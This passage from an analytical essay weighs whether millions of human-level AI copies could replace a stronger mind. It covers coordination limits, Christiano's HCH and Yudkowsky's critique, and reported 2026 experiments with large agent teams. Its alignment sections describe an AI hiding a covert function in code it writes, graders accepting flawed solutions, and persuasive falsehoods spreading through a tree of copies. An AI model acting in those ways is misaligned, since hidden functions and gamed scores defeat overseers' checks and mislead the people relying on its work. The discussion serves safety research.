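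AI research has two features that limit how far it can be split into parallel work. The first is serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten any single run, as faster chips would. Trying every possible model at once is also infeasible. Trammell calculates that merely storing every possible version of a model with ten trillion adjustable one-bit values would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

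The second feature is coordination. A million researchers need plans that don't overlap, and they have to learn from one another's results. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how human effort scales in work with AI, draws on Brooks's law. This is an observation from software engineering that the burden of communication grows with the square of a team's size. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of a thousand has almost 500,000.

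Trammell concedes that AI teams may be much easier to coordinate than human ones, because copies start with the same knowledge and can share their results directly. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But Trammell argues that there would still be a limit, which a fast-growing population of copies would eventually reach.

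That concession matters a great deal because the many-copies proposal needs only enough research to make a stronger mind unnecessary, not an explosion. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at their historical rate. Training that many people takes years, while a developer could add AI researchers in the same proportion within hours or weeks. Genewein and colleagues think it is a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of AI researchers would make a negligible difference. Trammell also expects automation to greatly accelerate innovation in many fields.

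MacAskill and Moorhouse anticipate a milder form of the problem. They suggest that AI researchers might take on the most divisible tasks first, leaving work that is harder to divide for those added later. In the formula, λ would then fall as the workforce grew. If λ were 3/4 for the first thousandfold increase and 1/4 for the next, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 1,000 times as fast. That is far below the 31,600 times expected if λ stayed at 3/4, but it would still transform science.

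The proposal's other answer is to run the copies faster, which helps even when reasoning can't be divided among them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* treats insight as serial, which would make speed more valuable than numbers wherever a project depends on new ideas. Speed does not help with a training run that takes the same time however fast the researchers think.

Nobody knows how high Trammell's limit is. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results could show at what size the extra agents begin to repeat one another's work or get in one another's way, and how much that size rises with better coordination tools.

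### Waiting for the outside world

The project that had to wait 20 days for a laboratory culture to grow is one case of a general rule. If a share w of a project consists of waiting, and the copies do the rest s times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program. Suppose a tenth of the project's time is spent waiting for experiments. Copies that think ten times as fast as humans would finish the project 5.3 times as fast. At 100 times human speed, they would finish it 9.2 times as fast, and at 1,000 times, 9.9 times as fast. However fast they think, the speedup can't exceed ten.

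The writer Gwern explores this limit in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*. The chamber, which comes from a Japanese cartoon, lets two people live through a year while one day passes outside. Gwern finds surprisingly few good uses for it. The occupants can't send an email or order a part, so a failed hard drive could ruin the year. Nobody outside can tell them that they have made a mistake. Google could shut its programmers in the chamber and get back a year's worth of code the next day, but it would still have to test the code under real conditions and deliver it to customers at the normal pace.

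Gwern then spends much of the essay arguing that a fast digital mind escapes most of these problems. It can use the internet, although at 365 times human speed a page that loads in one second seems to take six minutes. While it waits, it can turn to another project or slow itself down. It doesn't grow old, so it could earn a dozen doctorates without using up its best years. Gwern suspects that people who doubt the value of fast thinking are picturing a mind sealed in the chamber.

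The tenfold limit applies to each project, not to the total, so the freedom to change tasks weakens it. A workforce with a thousand projects can think about some while others wait for experiments to finish. If it has enough laboratories to run all the experiments, it can complete far more than ten times as many projects in a year. Switching between projects helps much less if the world needs one particular result and each experiment depends on the last.

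Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) comes closest to an expert judgement on the many-copies proposal. In March 2024 its interviewers asked five researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies, to imagine that 30 digital copies of each employee worked at their company. Each copy had the original's skills and thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much intellectual labour. The company also had enough extra computing power to run the copies, while its normal supply for experiments kept growing at the usual rate.

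The researchers estimated that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were. One expected 30 years of progress to take ten years, and the most optimistic expected 60 years of progress to take three. If thinking were the only bottleneck, the growth formula would give a gain of 30^(3/4) × 30, or about 385. The researchers' estimates were lower mainly because experiments need computing power and take time to run. One researcher said that the company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computers, so more ideas would not help enormously.

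If waiting explained the whole shortfall, a twentyfold gain would mean that about a twentieth of the work was delay that no amount of thinking could shorten, and a twofold gain would mean about half. Much of the disagreement was over how far clever researchers could reduce these delays. Running experiments at the smallest useful scale would speed them up by 5% in one estimate and tenfold in another. One researcher expected better allocation of people and computers to make whole projects 10 to 100 times as fast, while another put the gain at 5%. Small experiments can also mislead. For example, training on human feedback improves large language models but might not have improved the early ones.

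If a better mind could choose much better experiments, it would need fewer of them and spend less time waiting. One interviewee thought that even almost perfect choices would be little better than those competent researchers already make. On that view, a stronger mind would face nearly the same delays as the copies.

The sample was only five people, whom Forethought found through its own professional contacts and describes as most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. They discussed only AI research, which depends less on the physical world than robotics or biology does. One interviewee concluded that the best use of so much thinking might be to design laboratories that produce results faster.

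The need for real-world experience may also limit what AI can learn to do. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without having those problems to practise on, and that for most skills they come only from slow contact with the world. Programming is an exception because programmers leave the work itself online, while people in most other trades leave only descriptions and advice. Reed gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which can write compelling advice about the board game Dominion but doesn't play it very well.

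Reed argues that if the copies practised in simulations, they couldn't tell whether the simulations were any good. On a well-known programming test, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. AI researchers who worked in isolation and improved their systems against such tests would produce high scores and little real ability, which is the Goodhart problem that the proposal is meant to avoid. Some information also doesn't exist until customers or opponents react to something new.

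Reed warns readers that the essay makes bombastic claims, and the essay describes its central claim, about missing data, as partly a guess. It also argues against a different idea, that an isolated data centre will quickly produce superintelligence in every field. A stronger mind would need real problems to practise on as much as an ordinary one would. For the many-copies proposal, the argument is mainly a warning that copies may reach professional level in programming and mathematics long before they reach it in fields where professionals leave little record of their work.

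### Cheaper copies and more capable ones

Tadepalli turns the doubt about the first-year students into a model of AI research. In the model, research consists of many kinds of task, all of which matter, and people have to do the ones AI can't. AI can become more efficient at the tasks it can already perform, doing more work with the same amount of computing, which in effect gives the lab more copies. It can also become more capable, so that it can perform a larger share of the tasks.

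Efficiency alone eventually stops helping. As copies become cheaper, the tasks that only people can do hold up everything else. Even with an unlimited supply of copies, research capacity in the model cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is what the human researchers could produce without AI, α is the share of tasks that AI can perform, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If AI can perform half the tasks, unlimited copies multiply research capacity by at most about 6. If it can perform nine-tenths of them, the maximum is about 370. Making AI more capable without adding computing power is not enough either, because the lab has to spread the same computing power over more kinds of task.

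Tadepalli used the model to ask whether AI research could accelerate itself without more computing power or people. This requires each doubling of total research to at least double both the efficiency of AI and the limit set by the remaining human tasks. In the central estimate, a doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough, and raises the limit about elevenfold. When Tadepalli varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them.

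So more copies cannot replace capability in this model, but on recent trends a lab is more likely to run short of cheap copies than of tasks they can do. This makes the proposal look stronger than the example of the students suggests. "Capability" here means the share of human tasks that AI can perform, not ability beyond the human level. An AI that could do everything human researchers do would face no upper limit from missing tasks. The model therefore supports making AI able to do more of what humans do, but it doesn't show that anyone needs a mind better than a person's.

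The model cannot settle that question, because it counts superhuman skill at a task as greater efficiency. It treats many adequate attempts at a task as worth as much as one outstanding attempt, so the students can still replace Radford one task at a time. Tadepalli acknowledges this and notes that the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about which research to pursue. It also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which worried Forethought's interviewees most. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, and Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability.

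### What follows if the critics are right

If work is hard to divide among copies, developers have reason to build faster chips and better ways to coordinate the copies. If experiments are slow, they have reason to build better laboratories, though slow experiments would also delay a stronger mind unless it needed fewer of them. But if important discoveries are beyond the ability of competent professionals, developers who want those discoveries will have to train stronger minds, because nothing else can make up for the missing ability.

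Vinge expected that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would then push people to develop the more dangerous kind. A limit that kept every copy at human level would create the same temptation.

The failure would be most serious in alignment research, where the copies were supposed to work out how to make stronger systems safe. If that takes an idea no ordinary researcher would have, a million copies could work for years and produce only competent papers. The developer would then have to do without the idea or train a stronger mind to find it before anyone knew how to make that mind safe.

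## The view that enough scale is itself strong optimization

People who doubt that numbers can replace a better mind worry that a million copies would achieve too little. Other critics worry about what would follow if the copies succeeded. They argue that a workforce able to make transformative discoveries on demand would already be the kind of powerful optimizer that the proposal's supporters want to avoid, even if every worker in it were ordinary. The argument has three steps:

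1. A transformative result is a small target. Almost all possible molecules, proofs and research plans are useless, and very few would cure a disease or settle a hard problem.
2. A process that reliably hits small targets is a strong optimizer, whatever its parts are like.
3. Strong optimizers run into Goodhart's law, so the workforce as a whole will run into it even if no single copy would.

### Small targets

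The argument works only if a result is rare among what competent professionals would produce, not just among all possible outcomes.

Many of the results people hope for are also rare in this sense. Professionals don't regularly find cures for Alzheimer's disease, for example, which is why people would need a million copies to look for one. But some work is valuable because of its volume. Ten thousand translators could translate a national library, which would be too much for one, and every page would be the kind that translators ordinarily produce. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that translated a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. Copies could transform a field by doing a lot of this work without producing anything that would surprise a professional, and the argument doesn't apply to that kind of change.

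Anything that reliably hits small targets is a strong optimizer, almost by definition. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power doesn't depend on whether one genius or a million clerks did the work. It also doesn't depend on how they did it, though the method affects how much harm a flawed score can do.

Suppose a discovery takes twenty correct decisions in a row, and a competent researcher gets each one right half the time. A lab that can judge only finished projects will need about a million attempts for each success, and must then use scores to identify it. If one failed project in a thousand wrongly gets a high score, the lab will have about a thousand false successes for each real one. If researchers can instead test each decision before making the next, they need about two tries per decision, or forty in all. They can make the same discovery while choosing among only a few options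 at a time, and each test can be as simple as checking whether a compound dissolves in water.

Testing each step isn't always safe, because if every test has the same fault, the tests can lead researchers step by step to a bad result. But the example shows that a rare result doesn't have to come from optimizing one score very hard.

### What the history of science shows

Most of the disagreement is about the step from strong optimization to Goodhart's law. The law is about selection on a proxy, but people have found many rare and valuable things without pushing a single score to its limit. In the past century or so, scientists discovered penicillin, built the transistor and worked out the structure of DNA. They had different aims and disagreed about what good work was. They often succeeded because somebody understood why earlier attempts had failed, rather than by trying things until one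 scored well. Their results also had to pass many different tests, as rivals repeated the experiments and engineers built machines that depended on the answers.

Defenders of the argument can answer that human institutions often select on proxies. Journals favour striking results, universities promote people whose papers attract citations, and markets reward profit. The results are often consistent with Goodhart's law. In the 2010s, psychologists repeated large numbers of published experiments, and many did not give the original result. Tobacco companies became extremely good at selling cigarettes despite the harm they cause. This can happen without cheating, because an honest researcher who gets a striking result by luck is more likely to get a job than an equally honest one who doesn't.

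Science selects on proxies and still makes great discoveries, but the things that limit the damage from its proxies may not protect a workforce of copies. Human science is slow enough for people to notice when a measure has gone wrong. Its journals, companies and governments use different measures, and its researchers have different blind spots. A developer might give a million copies of one model a single score, and at 100 times human speed they would do ten years of work in about five weeks. The developer could instead set up rival teams with different measures and have people review the results at intervals. The argument therefore doesn't show that every large workforce is dangerous, only that the danger depends on how the workforce decides which results to keep, even if each copy is human-like.

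The developer may not make that decision alone. Genewein and colleagues describe economies in which AI agents would coordinate their work through auctions, prices and automatic ways of assigning credit. They think such a market could become better at optimizing than any participant could understand. Prices are proxies for what things are worth, so a workforce organised this way would select on proxies throughout.

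### HCH, a tree of copies of one person

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano devised a thought experiment about a huge collective with no outside score, which he describes in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). A man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

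A commenter on the post explains how such a tree could prove a theorem. Hugh can't prove it, but sees that he could if he had three smaller results, so he asks the machine for each of them. The copy who receives the first can't prove it either, so he splits it into three smaller ones. One of these is easy enough for the next copy to prove. The proofs then go back up the tree, and each copy combines the ones he receives. This works only if the questions keep getting smaller. If Hugh passed every question on unchanged, the chain of copies would never end and none of them would do any work.

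Another commenter asked what the tree could achieve if it had ten levels and each copy could think for one day and ask ten questions. That tree would have about 1.1 billion copies, which together would do roughly three million years of work. If each copy sent out all ten questions at once, the whole tree would finish after about ten days of thinking.

Christiano guessed that this might be roughly enough to go from knowing no calculus to general relativity. He said it depended on the person, and that copies would need to pass on pointers, which are references to material they haven't read in full. He also said most people weren't so optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't even long enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people in the tree would do all day. The guess is more a hope than a forecast, since nobody has built anything like this tree out of people.

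Christiano was mainly interested in whose values the tree would have. He called HCH the best way he knew to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment", meaning roughly what the person would conclude with far more time and help. Every step in the tree is something Hugh would do, so the tree should pursue what Hugh wants. This extends Cohen's case for imitation from one person to a billion copies working together.

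Yudkowsky, who became one of HCH's main critics, thought that exact imitation would avoid a serious problem. Suppose a developer rewards an AI for writing a program that solves Rubik's cubes. The developer can easily check that the program solves them, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly making the computer's memory send out radio signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would add a hidden function only if the programmer would.

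Even with exact copies, safety and ability are in tension. Christiano notes that the more guarded Hugh is, the more likely the system is to reflect his interests, but the less capable it becomes. A cautious Hugh might refuse to rely on an argument he can't follow, and some important discoveries may need such arguments.

The tension gets worse in the versions that somebody could build. Christiano defines three. In one, an AI predicts what a person would say after consulting the same AI. In another, a market makes the prediction. In the third, which he calls max-HCH, an AI looks for the answer that a person would rate most highly after consulting max-HCH. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH could probably be as capable as the AI it relied on, and that the other two probably couldn't. But max-HCH is also the version that brings back selection on a proxy, because each time a person asks a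 question, an AI searches for whatever answer will get a high rating.

Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of Christiano's text, considers having HCH rate the answers. An AI that maximized those ratings would be much more likely to choose good actions, but developers can't train one in the usual way because they can't get HCH's ratings. They would have to use the ratings of a person with limited help, which can be wrong.

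### Small errors and short thoughts

In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of Christiano's wider plan, which was to train AI systems to imitate people who consult AI assistants, then use the improved systems as the assistants and repeat. Christiano replied point by point.

Yudkowsky asked how quickly the safety of imitation disappears as the copies become less exact. The answer depends on the kind of error. An AI that was exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent would probably be about as trustworthy as he is. An AI that merely passed as human in conversation could have any dangerous property that people can't detect that way. Errors could also build up, because after the first round the AI has to imitate a group of imperfect imitations. Even if only one answer in a million were badly wrong in a way that Hugh's own answers never would be, a tree of 1.1 billion copies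 would contain about 1,100 such answers.

Like the commenter who disagreed with Cohen, Yudkowsky thought that imitating a person exactly is harder than surpassing human ability. An AI that could copy a person almost perfectly would therefore already be powerful enough to be dangerous, and its developers would need some other way to make it safe before using it to build a safe workforce.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his plan didn't depend on it. The copies would still make plenty of mistakes, but the aim was for these mistakes to make them less competent without giving them harmful goals. To that end, a more capable overseer, which could itself be a group of copies, would examine each new AI with access to its internal workings, and developers would search for situations in which the AI might fail disastrously. He considered both tasks hard and said that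 if either proved impossible, he would largely accept that his plan was doomed.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection, that people can apply their values only to what they understand, would hold even if every copy were perfect. He compared HCH to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for handling symbols. In Yudkowsky's view, the whole system can understand Chinese but the man doesn't, so he can't use it to order the food he likes. In the same way, a billion kind people could each do one small step of a computer program without knowing whether the program was helping anyone, and their kindness would have no effect on what it did.

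This extreme case proves that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but not that the copies in HCH would work like that. Yudkowsky made the worry more concrete by describing a group of intelligent people who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and have to stop work at the end of that day. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus and has no simple everyday metaphor. He thought they would either never get there or do so by carrying out a larger program that none of them understood.

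Christiano accepted that such a group could run a dangerous optimizer without meaning to, but not that this happens whenever a group becomes capable enough. He thought systems become misaligned because of particular optimization pressures. He hoped to start with weak agents that had no such pressures inside them, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He was therefore denying that a strong whole must run into Goodhart's law. The plan depends on whether people can divide hard thinking into pieces that make sense separately, which Christiano wanted to settle by experiment.

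Ought, a research organisation, ran one such experiment with people. Participants took turns working on a mathematical programming problem for a few minutes each, leaving notes for the next person in a shared document. One participant told John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and critic of HCH, that the notes were mostly useless. People spent their turns catching up and often repeated earlier work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem alone.

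That result is evidence against relying on very short thoughts, and it supports the critics who think one able person is worth more than a crowd. But a few minutes is much less than a day, and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted the poor result while expecting people to do much better with half an hour each. The many-copies proposal is even less vulnerable to this objection, since its copies could work on a problem for the equivalent of years. Yudkowsky thought that a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do good things, though it might still go wrong as a civilization. He doubted that Christiano's plan could use such copies, because it needed many examples of people doing the work, and collecting enough month-long examples would be impractical.

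### Messages that spread because they persuade

Wentworth has described how HCH could select on a proxy that nobody chose. A copy near the bottom of the tree might ignore its small question and write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with an argument that convinces the copy above to pass the message on. Even if every copy is honest and doing its best, a very large tree will contain many such messages, and the ones that get furthest will be those that best persuade readers to repeat them, whether or not they are true.

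In the tree with ten levels, the bottom level has a billion copies. If one in a million of them sends up a false but persuasive message, there are 1,000 such messages, and each must get past eight readers to reach the top. If each reader passes on such a message half the time, about four will reach the top. If each reader passes it on one time in ten, the chance that any will is only about one in 100,000. Adding another level at the bottom creates ten times as many messages but gives each one another reader to get past. A bigger tree is therefore more at risk from the bottom only if readers pass on more than one such message in ten.

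Some messages are more persuasive than others. Suppose 999 of the thousand each fool one reader in ten, and one message fools nine readers in ten. That one has a 43% chance of fooling all eight readers on its way to the top, while the other 999 almost certainly won't get there. The tree has then searched a billion answers for a persuasive falsehood, though no one intended it to. The eight readers may not even provide eight separate chances to catch it, since they are all copies of one person and an argument that fools one will probably fool the rest.

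A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that if the tree has no bottom, HCH could return the same text in reply to every question. The definition of HCH requires only that each answer be what Hugh would say after consulting the machine, and a text that brainwashes every reader into repeating it would meet this requirement. Christiano agreed that somebody would have to rule out such solutions and couldn't count on a method to avoid them by luck. A tree with a fixed number of levels doesn't have this problem, because the copies at the bottom have to answer without help.

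Wentworth's critics replied that real organisations are a poor guide to a tree of copies. The computer scientist Wei Dai pointed out that in economists' models most waste comes from people wanting different things. Copies of one person would share goals, and their supply would be practically unlimited. Shah added that the copies would have little reason for office politics, and that a developer could work out one good set of procedures and use it for all of them.

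Wentworth accepted the point about procedures but not the idea that shared goals solve most of the problem. Startups with about 20 people, where almost nobody was trying to take undue credit, still had trouble coordinating because it is hard to know what other people's work costs and what it is worth. Another participant gave the example of a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted one another but spent hours every week negotiating rules. Most of the negotiation stopped after they agreed that each person would estimate the infection risk of their own activities and pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Copies with identical goals might also adopt prices or ratings to save time, and would then be working toward a proxy.

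Another reply was that HCH could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising one another. Wentworth answered that this can't make up for missing knowledge at the top. If Hugh can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake, he probably can't tell who would be good at spotting the difference either, and more copies of him would have the same trouble.

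Experiments would help, since mixing the chemicals exposes a persuasive false claim about a reaction. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a group of copies that could run experiments. He thought copies of himself would watch for such false messages, but he wasn't confident that this would be enough. He suspected that most people believe a society of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are wrong.

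Neither side had evidence from a large group of copies, and Wentworth described his essay as a deliberately uncharitable account of his intuitions, not his considered view. Still, the mechanism requires only many messages, readers who can't check everything, and differences in how persuasive the messages are. Any workforce of a million copies would have all three. Genewein and colleagues list defence against such "persuasion cascades" among the open problems for groups of AI agents.

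### Ordinary copies in a superintelligent group

Genewein and colleagues list coordination among many human-level AIs as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new algorithms and AI that improves itself. They think numbers and speed alone might be enough, since it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of very fast human-level systems were collectively superintelligent.

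They also draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that organised groups can be agents in their own right. A fully automated corporation might in effect have beliefs and motives that none of its members had. Human companies already come close to this. A company can keep polluting a river even though no employee wants it to, because each department is meeting its own target and nobody is responsible for the river.

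If that is right, a developer can't show that a workforce is safe by showing that each copy is ordinary. Ordinary copies are still easier to supervise, and one with normal human scruples may refuse an order it recognises as harmful. But in a large organisation the harm may not be visible in any one task, so the copies may not recognise it.

It is uncertain how much copies of one model would gain from working as a group. Genewein and colleagues think human groups are more intelligent than their members mainly because a group can do more work at once and its members have different specialities. Copies clearly have the first advantage, but it is an open question whether different instructions and memories would make them different enough to have the second. In today's AI teams, specialisation is often superficial, and most of the gains come from doing tasks in parallel.

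AI groups might also not need the deep hierarchy of HCH. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee. A message from the bottom would then have to get past only one reader. A false claim would have fewer chances to spread from manager to manager, but there would also be fewer chances to stop it, and the whole organisation would depend on one copy's judgement.

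If the copies gain little from working together, the group will be less powerful and less dangerous, but also less likely to produce the discoveries that would make a stronger mind unnecessary. Developers who want those discoveries will therefore have to test whole organisations as well as single copies. Genewein and colleagues warn that nobody yet understands well how new behaviour emerges in systems of many agents.

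## What large teams of AI agents have achieved

In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents found a proof that settled one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Nothing else so far has resembled the many-copies proposal as closely. But nobody gave the same problem to a smaller team, so it is unclear how much the extra copies contributed. Several smaller experiments do compare teams of different sizes.

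### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest produces a vortex that shrinks and speeds up while its total energy stays finite.

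OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another. It assigned some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received some of these findings and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It succeeded about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in a form that a computer could check.

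If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total. That is about 100 years of nonstop thinking, or a year of full-time work by roughly 440 people. This total is an upper bound because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem during the run. On the same assumption, the 130 billion tokens they produced come to about 41 per second for each agent, and the 2.7 million messages they sent come to about three per hour for each agent. Both rates would be higher if fewer agents were running. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

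This success may owe more to the model's ability than to the number of agents. OpenAI describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It had been training the model only since August 28, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through. The model may be well above the level of a competent professional in mathematics, so the result is weaker evidence about what copies of a human-level model could do.

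Nearly 100 agents using the new model had already settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction), in about 50 hours. That is at most 5,000 hours of work, or about seven months for one agent. The Navier–Stokes proof took up to 176 times as much work. The problem may have been that much harder, or most of the 10,000 agents may have been repeating one another's work. OpenAI had also given those agents the Euler solution to start from. Nobody knows whether 100 agents with the same start would have finished in 88 hours, in a year, or at all.

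People also supplied an important part of the idea. Quanta Magazine reports that the agents relied heavily on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. While most of the field used computer simulations to look for singularities, Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to build one by hand in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, using infinitely many layers that were each a well-behaved solution. The method produced singularities, but the force needed to drive the combined flow wasn't smooth. The prize problem required a smooth force, and the agents overcame this last obstacle.

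Martínez-Zoroa's approach departed radically from everyone else's, which critics can cite as evidence that discoveries depend on rare people. Supporters can answer that the last obstacle had stopped Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba too. A second team, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, solved a version of the Euler problem with help from various AI models, so progress in this area didn't always require a workforce of thousands.

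### Small teams that share what they find

Controlled experiments keep the model fixed and change only the number of agents or whether they communicate. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, compared teams of identical agents with equal numbers of agents working alone. Team members have no manager and share a folder where they record findings, failures and scores. Each agent must claim a different approach from the others and should adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing that it produces clearly better results.

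The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games in which the player has to work out the rules, controls and goal without instructions. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older Anthropic model, because newer models already succeed easily. A group counted as solving a game if any member finished every level.

| Agents in the group | Games solved, working alone | Games solved, sharing findings | Lone agents needed to match the team |
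|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

Each communicating agent was worth four to seven agents working alone. When the team grew from three agents to five, its success rate rose slightly more than proportionally, so there was no sign of diminishing returns at this size.

The average hides large differences between games. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at all, and two of these account for more than four-fifths of their successes. In one of those two, lone agents failed all 64 attempts, while teams of five finished the game 65% of the time. The teams did something their members apparently couldn't do alone, which is what the many-copies proposal depends on.

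Park and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model of a project that has several steps. Suppose one agent would need 2 hours for the first step and 10 for the second, while another would need 8 and 3. Working alone, they would finish in 12 and 11 hours. If they share each success, the first agent completes the first step in 2 hours, the second agent completes the next in 3, and the project takes 5 hours. In general,

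time for lone agents = the smallest of the agents' total times

time for a team = the sum, over all steps, of the fastest agent's time for that step

If the agents search independently and each is equally likely to make the next breakthrough at any moment, doubling the team halves the expected time to that breakthrough. This would be a duplication parameter of 1 in the growth formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, better than the 3/4 they assume. But if ten agents follow the same few leads and search only as widely as three independent agents would, they will be no faster than those three.

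The same pattern appeared in work closer to research. One task was to write a program that packs irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. Twenty teams of three and 60 lone agents each had three hours, so both groups used the same number of agent-hours. The best team scored 0.945 and the best lone agent 0.883, against a previous record of 0.894. In the winning team, one agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most neighbours, but its program was too slow to benefit. A second agent read the suggestion, wrote a faster version and scored above 0.90. A third then made the rule also count contact with the sides of the rectangle.

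In another task, four agents had 96 hours to make the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Working together, they got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best of four agents working alone reached 3,160, and the best human solution was 2,461.

Sharing helped less when agents had little time or couldn't tell whether they were making progress. In the digit task, the team was behind for about the first hour. When Park and colleagues gave five agents a fifth of the usual number of moves each, the team did worse than one agent with all the moves on both games tested. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 computing tasks that mostly lack a reliable intermediate score. Pairs of communicating agents solved 60.7% of these tasks, while at least one of two agents working separately succeeded on 62.4%. That comparison used only a few trials, but it agrees with the model, in which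 a team has nothing to share when a project has a single checkable step.

### Larger teams

We can infer little about a million copies from a team of five. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested teams of up to 100 agents in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and worked for 12 hours on tasks where an automatic scorer could rate every attempt, such as speeding up software for graphics chips and translating a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

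On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried teams larger than ten, a single team's score rose at first as agents were added, but fell between 64 and 100 agents on all four. On two of the tasks, a team of 100 scored lower than the best of 100 agents that never communicated. When the 100 agents were split into ten separate teams of ten, the best team's result beat the single large team's by 8% to 30%.

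The reason seems to be that agents copy one another. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas quickly in a small team, but it can lead a large one to settle on a single approach too early.

Wang and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula. If B agents form teams of k, and the teams' scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score is about

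μ + σ × √(2 ln(B/k))

Here μ is the average score of a team of that size and σ is how much such teams' scores vary. Working together raises μ, while having more separate teams raises the second term, because one of them may do unusually well. If everyone joins one team, B/k is 1 and the second term is zero. In one task, which was to classify points in a network, a lone agent averaged 52.1 and the best of ten lone agents averaged 69.1. A team of ten averaged 79.0, so sharing added about ten points over ten separate tries.

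The study also tested directly whether using more agents can substitute for using a better model. A team of ten Qwen agents costs about as much to run as one or two agents that use GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger OpenAI model. On four of eight tasks, teams of the weaker model beat five agents of the stronger one at the same price. On the proof translation task, eight teams of the weaker model (80 agents) won by 52.0 to 47.9. On the other four tasks, the stronger model did at least as well. More copies can therefore sometimes make up for lower ability, but nobody has measured how the gap between these models compares with the gap between a competent researcher and an exceptional one.

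These results don't prove that teams stop improving at 64 agents. Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each larger size. In the teams of 64 and 100, the shared forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so agents may have had trouble locating useful older findings. With a better forum, performance might peak at a different team size.

### More agents or more time

Longer work sessions helped surprisingly little in these experiments. In theory, though, faster copies are more useful than extra ones, because a faster agent can finish a longer session in the same calendar time.

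When Wang and colleagues let a lone agent work on the network task for 12 hours instead of 6, its average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents sharing findings for 6 hours, the same total time, raised the average by 5.4 points. Park and colleagues found something similar when they gave one agent five times the usual number of moves. On the game that no lone agent had solved, this agent got past the early levels in at most 10% of trials, while teams of five with the same total number of moves finished the game 65% of the time.

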